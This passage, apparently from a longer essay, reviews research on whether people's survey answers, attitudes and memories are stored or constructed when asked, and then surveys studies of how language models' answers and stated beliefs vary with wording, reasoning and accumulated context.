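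The results do not show that the stable 20% to 40% had stored their opinions. Freeder and colleagues allow that some of these people may have no view on an issue such as health insurance until the interviewer asks, and then give their party's position because it is the first thing that comes to mind. They would give the same answer every time, even though they had stored only their party's position beforehand.

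### Certain and wrong

Questions of fact have right answers, so researchers can compare the stability of true and false beliefs. In many surveys, large numbers of people endorse political falsehoods, and some researchers treat a respondent who claims to be certain of one as having a firm false belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham 2023) tested whether such beliefs are firm by asking the same people again.

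Graham's model resembles Achen's. When a person states how likely it is that an answer is correct, the stated probability is

*p* + *ε*,

where *p* is what the person really believes and *ε* is an error that differs from one survey to the next. Without errors, people who say they are 90% certain would still give their answer a probability of 0.9 when asked again. With errors, the second figure will usually be lower, because some people overstated their certainty the first time. The follow-up probability, averaged over many people, estimates how strongly they believed the first answer.

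For example, one respondent was 87% certain that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate. In the follow-up, the same person was 75% certain that he had, which implies only a 25% probability for the original answer.

Graham ran five surveys on subjects including government budgets, science and COVID-19. Among people who said they were completely certain of their original answer, those who were right gave it an average probability of about 0.95 in the follow-up, compared with about 0.75 for those who were wrong.

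Belief in political falsehoods was mostly no more stable than belief in falsehoods that nobody campaigns for. People who were certain that vaccines cause autism, or that genetically modified food is unsafe, were no more consistent when asked again than people who were certain that electrons are larger than atoms, or that lasers work by focusing sound waves.

Some people might have learned the truth between surveys, or endorsed a falsehood only to support their party. So in one survey, Graham measured beliefs a second time in the same sitting, using bets with prizes of up to $100. Respondents chose between winning if their answer was right and winning with a fixed chance, such as 80%. Someone who chose to bet on their answer over an 80% chance, but preferred a 90% chance to betting on their answer, must have thought they were between 80% and 90% likely to be right. People who had claimed complete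 certainty about a falsehood that suited their party bet as if it had about a 78% chance of being true.

Graham distinguishes two kinds of guess. A blind guesser brings nothing relevant to mind and might as well toss a coin. Someone who makes a miseducated guess reasons from things they do remember, which favour the wrong answer without settling the matter. Four respondents explained how they had reached their answers:

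| False answer | The respondent's reasoning | Probability at first | Probability in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton did not use her private server for classified information | Knew about the server but doubted that she had used it for classified material | 87% | 40% |
| Obama never released his birth certificate | Couldn't recall seeing one, and thought that it would have ended the argument | 87% | 25% |
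| The Mueller report said that Donald Trump personally conspired with Russia | Didn't know the wording but remembered some mention of collusion | 57% | 94% |
| Trump was never recorded saying that he grabs women without consent | Thought the media had spread a lot of disinformation about Trump | 81% | 99% |

These people all worked out the false answer from something else, and none of them describes remembering the answer itself. Two had become more confident in it by the second survey, so a miseducated guess can look quite stable.

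The average of 0.75 could also come from a group in which some people firmly believe the falsehood and others firmly believe the truth but slipped the first time, so it does not show that most people who are certain and wrong are guessing in this way. Suppose that 900 people out of 1,000 firmly believe the truth, 100 firmly believe the falsehood, and everyone has a 5% chance of misreading the question or choosing an answer by mistake. The first survey will get 140 wrong answers, 95 from people who believe the falsehood and 45 from slips. Only 66% of those 140 people will give the wrong answer again, while 94% of the people who were right will repeat their answer, even though nobody guessed and everyone was equally likely to slip.

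Some of the wrong answers in Graham's surveys look like slips. On the question about Clinton's server, 94% of people were right at first, and those who were wrong later gave their original answer a probability of only 0.31, where blind guessing would have produced about 0.5. In two surveys, people who had denied that the planet had warmed later gave that answer probabilities of 0.45 and 0.43. But in at least some of the surveys, the labels on the certainty scale repeated the chosen answer, so people had a chance to notice a slip. Graham also found that a short training exercise in using the scale made false beliefs more stable between surveys, so part of the problem was how people turned their thoughts into a number.

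Whichever explanation is right, one confident wrong answer is weak evidence of a firm false belief, though how weak depends on the question. In Graham's surveys, the most stable falsehood was that Trump had cut the budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the pandemic. People who were completely certain of this gave it an average probability of 0.86 in the follow-up. Those who correctly said he had not cut it gave their answer only 0.54, so many of them had probably guessed. A correct answer to a two-option question is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct birthday, because it is easier to guess.

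### Corrections that seem to backfire

An unstable answer can also look like a change of mind. Psychologists have long debated whether correcting a false claim sometimes makes people believe it more, which they call the backfire effect. The usual evidence is that some people rate the claim higher after the correction than before.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, ran two experiments in which 388 and 532 participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. About half read a correction after each false claim. In the first experiment, an average of 12.65% of the corrected participants raised their rating of a claim by at least two points, compared with 24.03% of the uncorrected participants. Without the uncorrected group, the 12.65% would suggest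 that the corrections had misled roughly one person in eight.

Random variation alone can produce a figure like that. Someone who picks at random between 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 each time will raise their rating by two or more points 24% of the time. Repetition also made the uncorrected participants slightly more inclined to believe the claims.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues then measured each claim's reliability, or how closely people's second ratings followed their first when they had seen no correction. The less reliable the claim, the more often correcting it appeared to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Corrections were no more likely to backfire for claims that people considered important, although a popular explanation of the effect predicts they would be.

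Low reliability, like the changing answers in Converse's panel, may arise because the ratings measure beliefs poorly or because people have no settled belief. Swire-Thompson and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, but their results give some reason to suspect unsettled beliefs, since ratings of less familiar claims tended to be less reliable. One of the claims closest to backfiring was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. The American participants could hardly have misunderstood this claim, but many had probably never thought about it.

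Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several questions about each belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did this when it repeated an earlier experiment that had reported a backfire effect, and did not find one.

Some apparent backfires may still be real. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which participants who had reason to distrust a correction relied more on the false claim when they answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales. One reasoned that if the authorities were denying that a sports arena had caused the government's deficit, then it probably had. That participant's belief may have been new, but it was a response to the correction rather than a random error.

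## Experiments in which the question changes a person's answer

A panel survey can show that people changed their answers, but other events between interviews may have caused the change. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking randomly chosen groups different questions on the same day, followed by a question that all the groups share. If the groups' answers to the shared question differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier questions must have caused the difference.

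Experiments have found that a question can influence what people think about while they answer it, and that answering can change what they remember afterwards.

### Marriage and life satisfaction

In 1991, Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai published an experiment in which 100 people rated how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.32 among those who rated life first and 0.67 among those who rated the relationship first. The order shouldn't matter if people simply look up a standing judgement of their lives.

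The researchers proposed that nobody can review a whole life in a few seconds, so people judge it by whatever is already on their minds, and the first question had made them think about their relationship. In another version, the interviewer introduced the two questions together, as questions about two areas of life. The correlation then dropped to 0.18, although the relationship must have been just as much on people's minds. People had apparently taken "life as a whole" to mean the rest of their life, since they had just described their relationship. So the order of questions can also affect answers by changing how people interpret the second question.

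The experiment became a standard example of how easily questions change answers, but a large international project that repeated it in 2018 with 7,460 people did not reproduce its result. The correlation between the two answers was 0.44 when the question about life came first and 0.38 when the question about the relationship came first, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original finding. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, records the replication as failed.

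Most participants in the project had already done other tasks, which might have given them other things to think about. But among the 470 who answered these questions before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. This result is consistent with a modest effect, such as a rise from 0.41 to 0.55, but not with one as large as the original. The original groups had only about 50 people each, too few for a precise estimate.

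Other evidence also suggests the effect is small. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used data from people who rated their lives more than once in a single interview, and again over up to four years. The topics they discussed between ratings had only small effects on the final one. According to Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological findings, the strong effects come from a few studies by Schwarz and Strack, while other researchers found much weaker and often unreliable ones.

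### Communist reporters and an invented law

Another question-order effect has a better replication record. In an American survey in 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries to send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it came just after a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%.

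The usual explanation is that the question about American reporters made people think of fairness. They probably already believed that both sides should follow the same rules, but many didn't apply this principle to foreign reporters unless they were asked about American reporters first.

We can learn little about individuals from these percentages. If the earlier question only changed answers from no to yes, 37% of people in 1948 would have answered differently in the other order. But it might also have turned some people against foreign reporters. The percentages would be the same if 64% of people switched from no to yes and 27% from yes to no, for a total of 91%. Even if we knew the true share, we couldn't tell whether a particular person who said yes had held that view for years. Similarly, an experiment that finds no average difference may include people whose answers changed in opposite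 directions.

Questions about things that don't exist give clearer evidence that people can assemble an opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The act didn't exist, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

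These respondents can't have been reporting a stored opinion about the act, though some may have confused it with a real law. They weren't necessarily answering at random, either. In a later experiment, Strack, Schwarz and Michaela Wänke asked German students about an "educational contribution" that the researchers had made up and did not explain. Some students had just estimated how much Americans pay in tuition fees, and others how much financial support Swedish students receive from their government. Those asked about Sweden were more favourable to the contribution. Students seem to have sensibly used the earlier question to work out whether they would be paying the money or receiving it.

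Questions about invented issues show that people can produce an opinion on the spot, but not how often they do so on real issues. Most respondents in Cincinnati gave no opinion on the imaginary act, and someone who made up an opinion about it may still have a settled one about abortion.

### Schwarz and Fazio on attitudes

Effects like these led Schwarz to his view that people construct their attitudes when they need them. For example, *Attitudes Over Time* (Brown and Albarracin, 2021) describes an experiment in which Diederik Stapel and Schwarz asked Americans to evaluate the Republican Party after a question about Colin Powell, a very popular general. People who were asked which party Powell had recently joined rated the Republicans more favourably than people who were asked about his refusal to run as the party's presidential candidate. The first question presumably led people to count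 Powell as part of the party, while the second led them to compare the party with him.

Schwarz also argues that context affects even reactions that people don't have time to think about. Psychologists had hoped that fast tests would bypass deliberate answers and measure the underlying attitude. In one such test, photographs of black faces produced more negative reactions against a street background than against a church interior. People also react automatically to objects they have never seen, for which they can't have stored an evaluation.

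Russell Fazio defends the view that people store attitudes in memory. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, treats an attitude as a link between a thing and a summary evaluation of it, such as the link between cockroaches and "yuck". The link may be strong, weak or missing. Fazio accepts that people have to construct an attitude when it is missing, for example when they vote on a candidate they have barely heard of. But he rejects the idea that they construct every attitude from scratch.

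One of his arguments is that this idea leads to an infinite regress. Suppose someone likes a new car because it is quiet and cheap to run. If they construct every evaluation, they must also work out why quietness is good, and then why the reasons for that are good. At some point, they need an evaluation they have already learned. So people must store some evaluations, but these might concern noise and money rather than the car.

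Fazio also argues that forgetting the result would be wasteful. A young child counts two red balls and then two blue ones to find out how many there are, but eventually just remembers that two and two make four. Similarly, someone may remember that a film was boring long after forgetting the plot. A person can therefore assemble an answer on one occasion and have it in memory by the next.

He also replies that the background in the church and street photographs changes what people think they are looking at, much as a glass of water is a different thing to someone who is thirsty. Their attitude to each kind of thing may be quite stable. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can explain almost any change in an answer by saying the person was judging a different object.

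### What response times show

Fazio's best evidence comes from experiments in which people see the name of something they have no reason to evaluate. Tormala and Rucker (2025) describe a typical one in *Attitudes*. A word such as "strawberries" or "bombs" flashes on a screen for a fraction of a second, followed by an adjective such as "beautiful" or "hideous". Participants only have to classify the adjective as good or bad, but they do so faster if they feel the same way about the thing the first word names. The effect is stronger if they have recently expressed their attitude to that thing several times.

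Practice in ignoring an attitude has the opposite effect. Fazio describes experiments in which people read out words such as "holiday" and "disease" about 40 times as the words slowly appeared from behind a pattern of dots. Their feelings about the things named did not help them do this. Afterwards, these words produced weaker automatic reactions than words they had not practised, even a day later. This is hard to explain unless memory holds something that practice can strengthen or weaken.

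If strong attitudes come from memory, they should also be harder to disturb. Sara Hodges and Timothy Wilson asked people for their attitude and later had them explain their reasons before giving it again. Listing reasons can shift an attitude, because the reasons easiest to put into words may not be typical of what the person thinks. People who answered quickly the first time were less affected than those who answered slowly, although both groups' reasons fitted their original answers equally well.

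Schwarz cites a review by Jon Krosnick and Robert Abelson that reached the opposite conclusion about question wording and order. The idea that weaker attitudes are more open to such effects, they wrote, had "clearly been disconfirmed". The two sides may be measuring different things. Krosnick's experiments with Schuman concerned how intense, important and certain people's attitudes were, while Hodges and Wilson measured how quickly people answered. A voter can care deeply about immigration and still not have a ready answer to a question about work permits.

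However, a fast answer is not necessarily a stored one. *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011) proposes a model in which people draw considerations from memory, as in Zaller and Feldman's account. In one version of the model, they stop once several considerations in a row favor the same answer.

Suppose the number is three. Someone whose considerations about a bypass are all favourable will stop after three draws, while someone who is evenly divided will need seven on average. A woman with seven considerations in favour and three against will usually say yes, after an average of 5.6 draws. When she says no, it will take her an average of 6.1. So the model predicts that people with one-sided considerations will answer quickly, and that people will be slower when they give an answer that is unusual for them. Koriat and Adiv found that people were slower to give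 such unusual answers and less confident in them, which their model explains without assuming a stored answer.

A better test is whether one judgement speeds up the next. If people work out whether they like a car from its features, judging the features first should make the overall judgement faster, but it should help much less if they already have an overall opinion in memory. Nayakankuppam, Priester and colleagues (2018), in *Construction and retrieval of evaluative judgments*, compared response times for overall evaluations and judgements of attributes in two experiments, and tracked people's eye movements in a third. All three supported a compromise, in which people often retrieve an evaluation when their attitude is strong and often construct one when it is weak.

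Most researchers now accept a compromise like this. Tormala and Rucker report a general consensus that people can store attitudes and retrieve them when needed, though they may construct some on the spot. Brown and Albarracin likewise think each side is probably right about part of what happens. The word "often" in the compromise matters because a strong attitude makes retrieval more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

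### How answering changes later answers

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published an experiment in which 150 students watched a short film of a car accident. The researchers asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They did not ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who had not been asked about speed.

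Changing one word apparently more than doubled the number of false reports. But seven people in the "hit" group also reported glass, so about seven of the 16 in the "smashed" group would probably have done so anyway. We can't tell from the experiment which seven. The word "smashed" also did not lead most people who heard it to report glass.

Answering can also preserve a memory. In an experiment published in 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 students read short passages about scientific topics. The students then either reread a passage or wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without seeing the correct version. The table gives the share of the passage they recalled in a final test.

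| Delay before the final test | Read the passage twice | Read it once and recalled it once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the passage did slightly better on a test five minutes later, but those who practised recalling it did clearly better after two days or a week. Practising recall gave them no new information, so it must have made what they had already learned easier to recall.

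An interview can therefore help to settle the answers people give in a later one. Answering can also affect what people notice. In experiments by Fazio and colleagues, some participants repeatedly rated how attractive they found photographs of students, while others estimated the students' heights. Those who had rated attractiveness later found it harder to spot that a photograph had been slightly altered.

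### Whether recalling a memory makes it changeable

Recalling a memory may even make it briefly unstable, so that the brain has to store it again, a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues reported that rats that had learned to fear a tone lost much of that fear if they heard the tone again and then received a drug that blocks protein production in part of the brain. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone again.

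If human memories work in the same way, a question could open a memory to revision. An experiment by Matthew Walker and colleagues in 2003 seemed to show that they do. People learned to tap out a sequence with their fingers, and the next day they learned a second sequence. On day three, those who had briefly practised the first sequence just before learning the second were much less accurate on the first. Those who had not practised it again showed no such loss.

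In 2016, Tom Hardwicke and colleagues closely repeated this experiment four times, with 64 people in total, and did not find the loss of accuracy. They also ran three experiments with 48 people, who had to remember sequences similar to phone numbers or passwords. Recalling the first sequence seemed to protect it, as Roediger and Karpicke's results would suggest. These findings leave little reason to expect that an ordinary question will make someone's memory open to rewriting, though they don't overturn the work on rats, which used drugs rather than new learning.

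### Revised knowledge or a different route to it

A question that changes someone's later answer may have changed what they know or only which part of their knowledge comes to mind. Koriat and Adiv use an older distinction between available information, which is stored in memory, and accessible information, which the person can recall at the moment. The reporter question almost certainly changed only what was accessible, since it taught people nothing about fairness.

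Loftus and Palmer's result is harder to classify. They thought the film and the later question had merged into one memory, so the students really did remember a worse accident. But the students' memory of the film may have stayed the same, and a week later they may have also remembered that the cars had "smashed" and reasoned that there must have been glass.

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza found a way to separate such possibilities in 1985. Their participants saw slides of a theft that included a hammer, and some then read an account that called it a screwdriver. When the choice was between a hammer and a screwdriver, 72% of the people who had not been misled chose correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. When the choice was between a hammer and a wrench, the figures were 75% and 72%, which suggests that the false account had destroyed few people's memory of the hammer.

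People who have forgotten the tool should guess the hammer half the time. A score of 75% therefore suggests that about 50% of people remembered it, and a score of 72% suggests about 44%. If the false account had erased half the memories, the second score would have been about 63%. Most of the misled people who chose the screwdriver had therefore either never remembered the hammer or still had some memory of it. Some later experiments with the same kind of test did find a small loss, so misleading information may occasionally damage a memory as well as compete with it.

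Attitudes may survive contrary information in a similar way. In *Formation, Representation, and Activation of Contextualized Attitudes*, Gawronski, Ye and colleagues give the example of someone who forms a good impression of a new colleague at work and then sees them behave badly at the gym. In their theory, the bad behaviour doesn't erase the first impression. Because it is surprising, the observer pays more attention to the surroundings and so links the new information to the gym in memory. The observer should therefore judge the colleague badly at the gym but well at work and in places where the two have never met.

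Gawronski and colleagues designed the theory to make predictions in advance. Earlier experiments had confirmed that first impressions can return in a new setting. Impressions also stopped depending on the setting when the researchers reduced people's attention to the background while they learned the contrary information, as the theory predicts.

If the good impression returns in a new place, the bad behaviour at the gym can't have replaced it. But the observer may have stored the impression itself, or may have remembered the colleague's good behaviour and formed the same impression from it again.

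## Tests of language models across wordings and conversations

Experimenters who compare two wordings of a question usually have to put them to different people, so they learn about groups rather than individuals. With a language model, they can put both wordings to the same model in separate conversations and see which answers change.

In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and even their ranking, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The same year, Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for a single model, Llama-2-70B-chat.

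### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the usual scoring methods exaggerated the problem. Some scoring programs search for the answer in a fixed format. Others skip the written reply and check which option the model gave the highest probability. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

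On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the rigid scoring rules, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under those rules, but only half a point when the language model marked the answers. Both methods gave steady scores on a maths benchmark whose scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions. Much of the early sensitivity to wording therefore came from the scoring.

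But, as in experiments on people, the average can stay steady while individual answers change in opposite directions. To check the automatic marking, people marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. The template affected whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

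Stronger models also lose accuracy when the wording changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change, they measured the drop in accuracy under the most damaging version, averaged over six benchmarks. With typos and other changes to words, accuracy fell by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5. With paraphrases, it fell by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was using very little reasoning, so it can probably do better. Typos and missing words make a question harder for people too, so the losses from paraphrasing are better evidence of how far a model's knowledge depends on wording.

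Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in correctness came from the wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The second part is zero if the wording never affects whether an answer is correct. It made up about half the total for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these shares may include some random variation.

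A large share of the variance can come from a small share of the questions. Suppose a model gets 85% of the questions right in every wording, 5% wrong in every wording, and the remaining 10% right in half of their wordings. Its average score is 90%, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Wording contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 28% of the total, although it changes the result on only 10% of the questions.

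### Facts and opinions

Questions about opinions have no correct answer that could keep a model's responses consistent. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of questions about opinions and values, including the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of versions of a question that received the most common answer. If a model agrees with a statement in nine of 12 versions and disagrees in the other three, its consistency is 0.75.

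| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for the order of options are suspiciously low. Suppose a program moves four options through every position. A model that always picks the first position will choose each option a quarter of the time and score 0.25. But a model that always picks the same option will also score 0.25 if the program compares the letters instead of the options they label. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer through the reordering "when one exists", so it is unclear how they scored questions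 of opinion.

Even for facts, 0.485 is hard to reconcile with the results of Hua and colleagues, whose four open models got 83% to 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions right. A model that is usually right must usually choose the same option. Without this row, the averages are 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions.

The remaining gap fits the idea that models, like people, assemble opinions more often than facts, but it is small, and the answer scales could explain part of it. "Agree" and "strongly agree" are so close that a slight shift counts as a different answer, whereas the options in a factual question are usually further apart. Layout and labels also mattered more than synonyms or paraphrases, even for opinions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that, in small models, the template typically affected the raw output scores more than the question did.

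### Do stable answers tend to be correct?

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) kept the wording of each question and added an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The sentence is on the same topic but doesn't help answer the question. Sixteen models answered each question from six benchmarks 30 times without an added sentence and 30 times with one. Another ten models took only a benchmark of school statistics questions.

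The smaller the difference between the two sets of answers, the more likely the model was to be right. When a correct answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the correct one was more stable 92% of the time for arithmetic word problems and 82% for short factual questions, but only 60% for statistics. Guessing would give 50%. When stability was measured instead by repeating the original question and checking how often the answers agreed, the figures were slightly lower, at 86%, 79% and 58%.

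For factual questions, this makes sense if the model has stored the right answer, since a model that doesn't know the title of Rosalía's 2019 EP could come up with many wrong ones. But the method worked best on the arithmetic problems, such as subtracting 295 visitors from 317, where the models had to work out the answer. Stability is therefore evidence that an answer is correct, whether the model stored it or calculated it.

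However, Wu and colleagues found some questions that models kept answering wrongly whatever sentence came first, including a cluster on the statistics benchmark. They suggest that these questions trigger misconceptions that many models share. Someone who checked only for consistency would mistake these wrong answers for knowledge.

### Using the same knowledge in different ways

Each of these tests uses only one kind of question. It is harder for a model to be consistent when it has to use its knowledge in different ways. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models for numbers such as the lengths of rivers, and separately asked which of two rivers was longer. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers, even though following those numbers would have made the choices more accurate.

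The smallest models' choices were little better than chance. They depended heavily on which river came first in the question, and also on which was better known. Like Jack, who could say how he knew Beatrice Ogden but not who lived in 23-H, these models could use information for one purpose but not another. Larger models used their own numbers more, as did models of every size when they reasoned step by step.

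### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took this kind of test much further. They asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man who reported no diabetes or high blood pressure.
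- In the game cases, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one.
- In the scientific cases, the model read about a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the event was, using a number, a verbal scale or a set of ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated conditions, with four in each of three forms.

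The three forms are equivalent if the numbers match. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has kidney disease. The first form tells the model to screen if *p* is at least 33.3%. The second offers a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. On average, the bet gains

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above one third. The third form says that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. Screening then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not screening has an expected cost of 2*p*, so screening is better when 1 − *p* < 2*p*. This again means that *p* is above one third. A model with a definite belief about the patient should therefore make the same choice in all three forms, unless it has some extra reason such as a dislike of gambling.

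Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, where *a* = 1 means yes, their model is

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Each case has its own value of *z*, which stays the same across all 16 questions about that case. Each question has its own *α* and *β*, which stay the same across all the cases in a domain. Yes becomes more likely than no at logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*, and *β* also determines how sharp the change is.

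A model that follows the instruction to screen at 33.3% should switch at *z* = 1/3, where the logit is about −0.69. If *β* is 5, then *α* has to be about 3.47, and the model will recommend screening 3% of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 97% of the time when *z* is 0.5. If *β* is only 1, then *α* is 0.69, and the model has the right threshold but follows it loosely, recommending screening 33% and 67% of the time for the same two beliefs.

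The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from some of the cases and tested the predictions on others. In the main test, they inferred *z* from a model's statements about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the same in reverse. The score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the best models, predictions remained accurate for a form of question or a domain that the researchers had left out when estimating *α* and *β*. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

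For the best models, asking for a probability was nearly as good as using all the other answers. That one question captured over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as improvement over guessing. It worked much less well for weak models, which also treated the equivalent forms differently and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. These differences between forms had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison.

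### How much depends on the reasoning

The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and that reasoning can vary because tokens are drawn at random. To test how much this mattered, Smolin and Wilder had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five probability estimates after each piece, for 25 estimates per case. About half of the variation among the estimates for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them.

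Suppose a model reasons about a patient twice, focusing once on his age and once on his healthy weight. Its estimates will tend to be higher after the first piece of reasoning, although the patient and the model's parameters are the same. In the terms used earlier, these are two instances of one model with different degrees of belief. Answers from one instance still helped to predict another instance's answers, but usually less well than that other instance's own answers did.

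Smolin and Wilder tested only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 in this way, so the share may differ for stronger models. Half of the variation may also be small in absolute terms. If all 25 estimates for a patient fall between 28% and 32%, the choice of reasoning hardly changes the estimate.

### A stored belief or the same calculation each time?

A good fit does not show that a model had already stored a belief about the case. Suppose a clinic has a spreadsheet that calculates the risk of kidney disease from age and weight, then compares that risk with whatever threshold the doctor enters. One number per patient would perfectly predict the outcome of every comparison. But the spreadsheet stores only the formula, and it calculates a patient's number when somebody types in the profile.

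The language models were in a similar position. They may have seen some of the survey experiments in training, but they are very unlikely to have stored an opinion about whether a player called Jamie was a werewolf in one particular game. They had to form a judgement from the transcript afresh for each of the 16 questions. The high scores are good evidence that capable models do this in a stable way, as the looking program does when it solves the Tower of Hanoi. The effect of the reasoning suggests that a model puts together part of each judgement as it writes.

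Smolin and Wilder claim only that degrees of belief are useful for predicting what capable models do. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist would probably count such a pattern of behaviour as a belief, whatever produced it. Correct answers about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, would be better evidence that a model had stored the information.

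### Belief change as text accumulates

Smolin and Wilder's cases stayed the same from one question to the next. In ordinary use, though, the context window grows with each reply, and users may add arguments or whole documents. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such additions by asking a model a question, giving it something to discuss or read, and then asking the question again.

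In the debates, two models from different companies took opposite sides and tried to persuade each other for ten rounds. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to help with a potentially unsafe request, and the researchers ran each debate three times. GPT-5 changed its stated view 54.7% of the time. It moved an average of 29 points from its original position on a scale from 0 to 100, so most of these changes were probably not just small shifts across the midpoint.

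Grok 4's figure of 27.2% comes from a different experiment, in which nobody tried to persuade it. It read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and answered 51 questions on political issues such as gun control and abortion. In a third experiment, models searched for material themselves and wrote a report.

Geng and colleagues also tested how models behave. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might have to choose a restaurant for a user. The models did these tasks by selecting from a set of software tools, and another language model judged which view the selection implied. The table shows how often each model's stated view and behaviour changed.

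| Model | Debate: stated view | Reading: stated view | Own research: stated view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: behaviour | Own research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 40.0% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0% | 9.5% | – | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2% | 10.8% | – | 23.3% | 24.7% |
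| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 17.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

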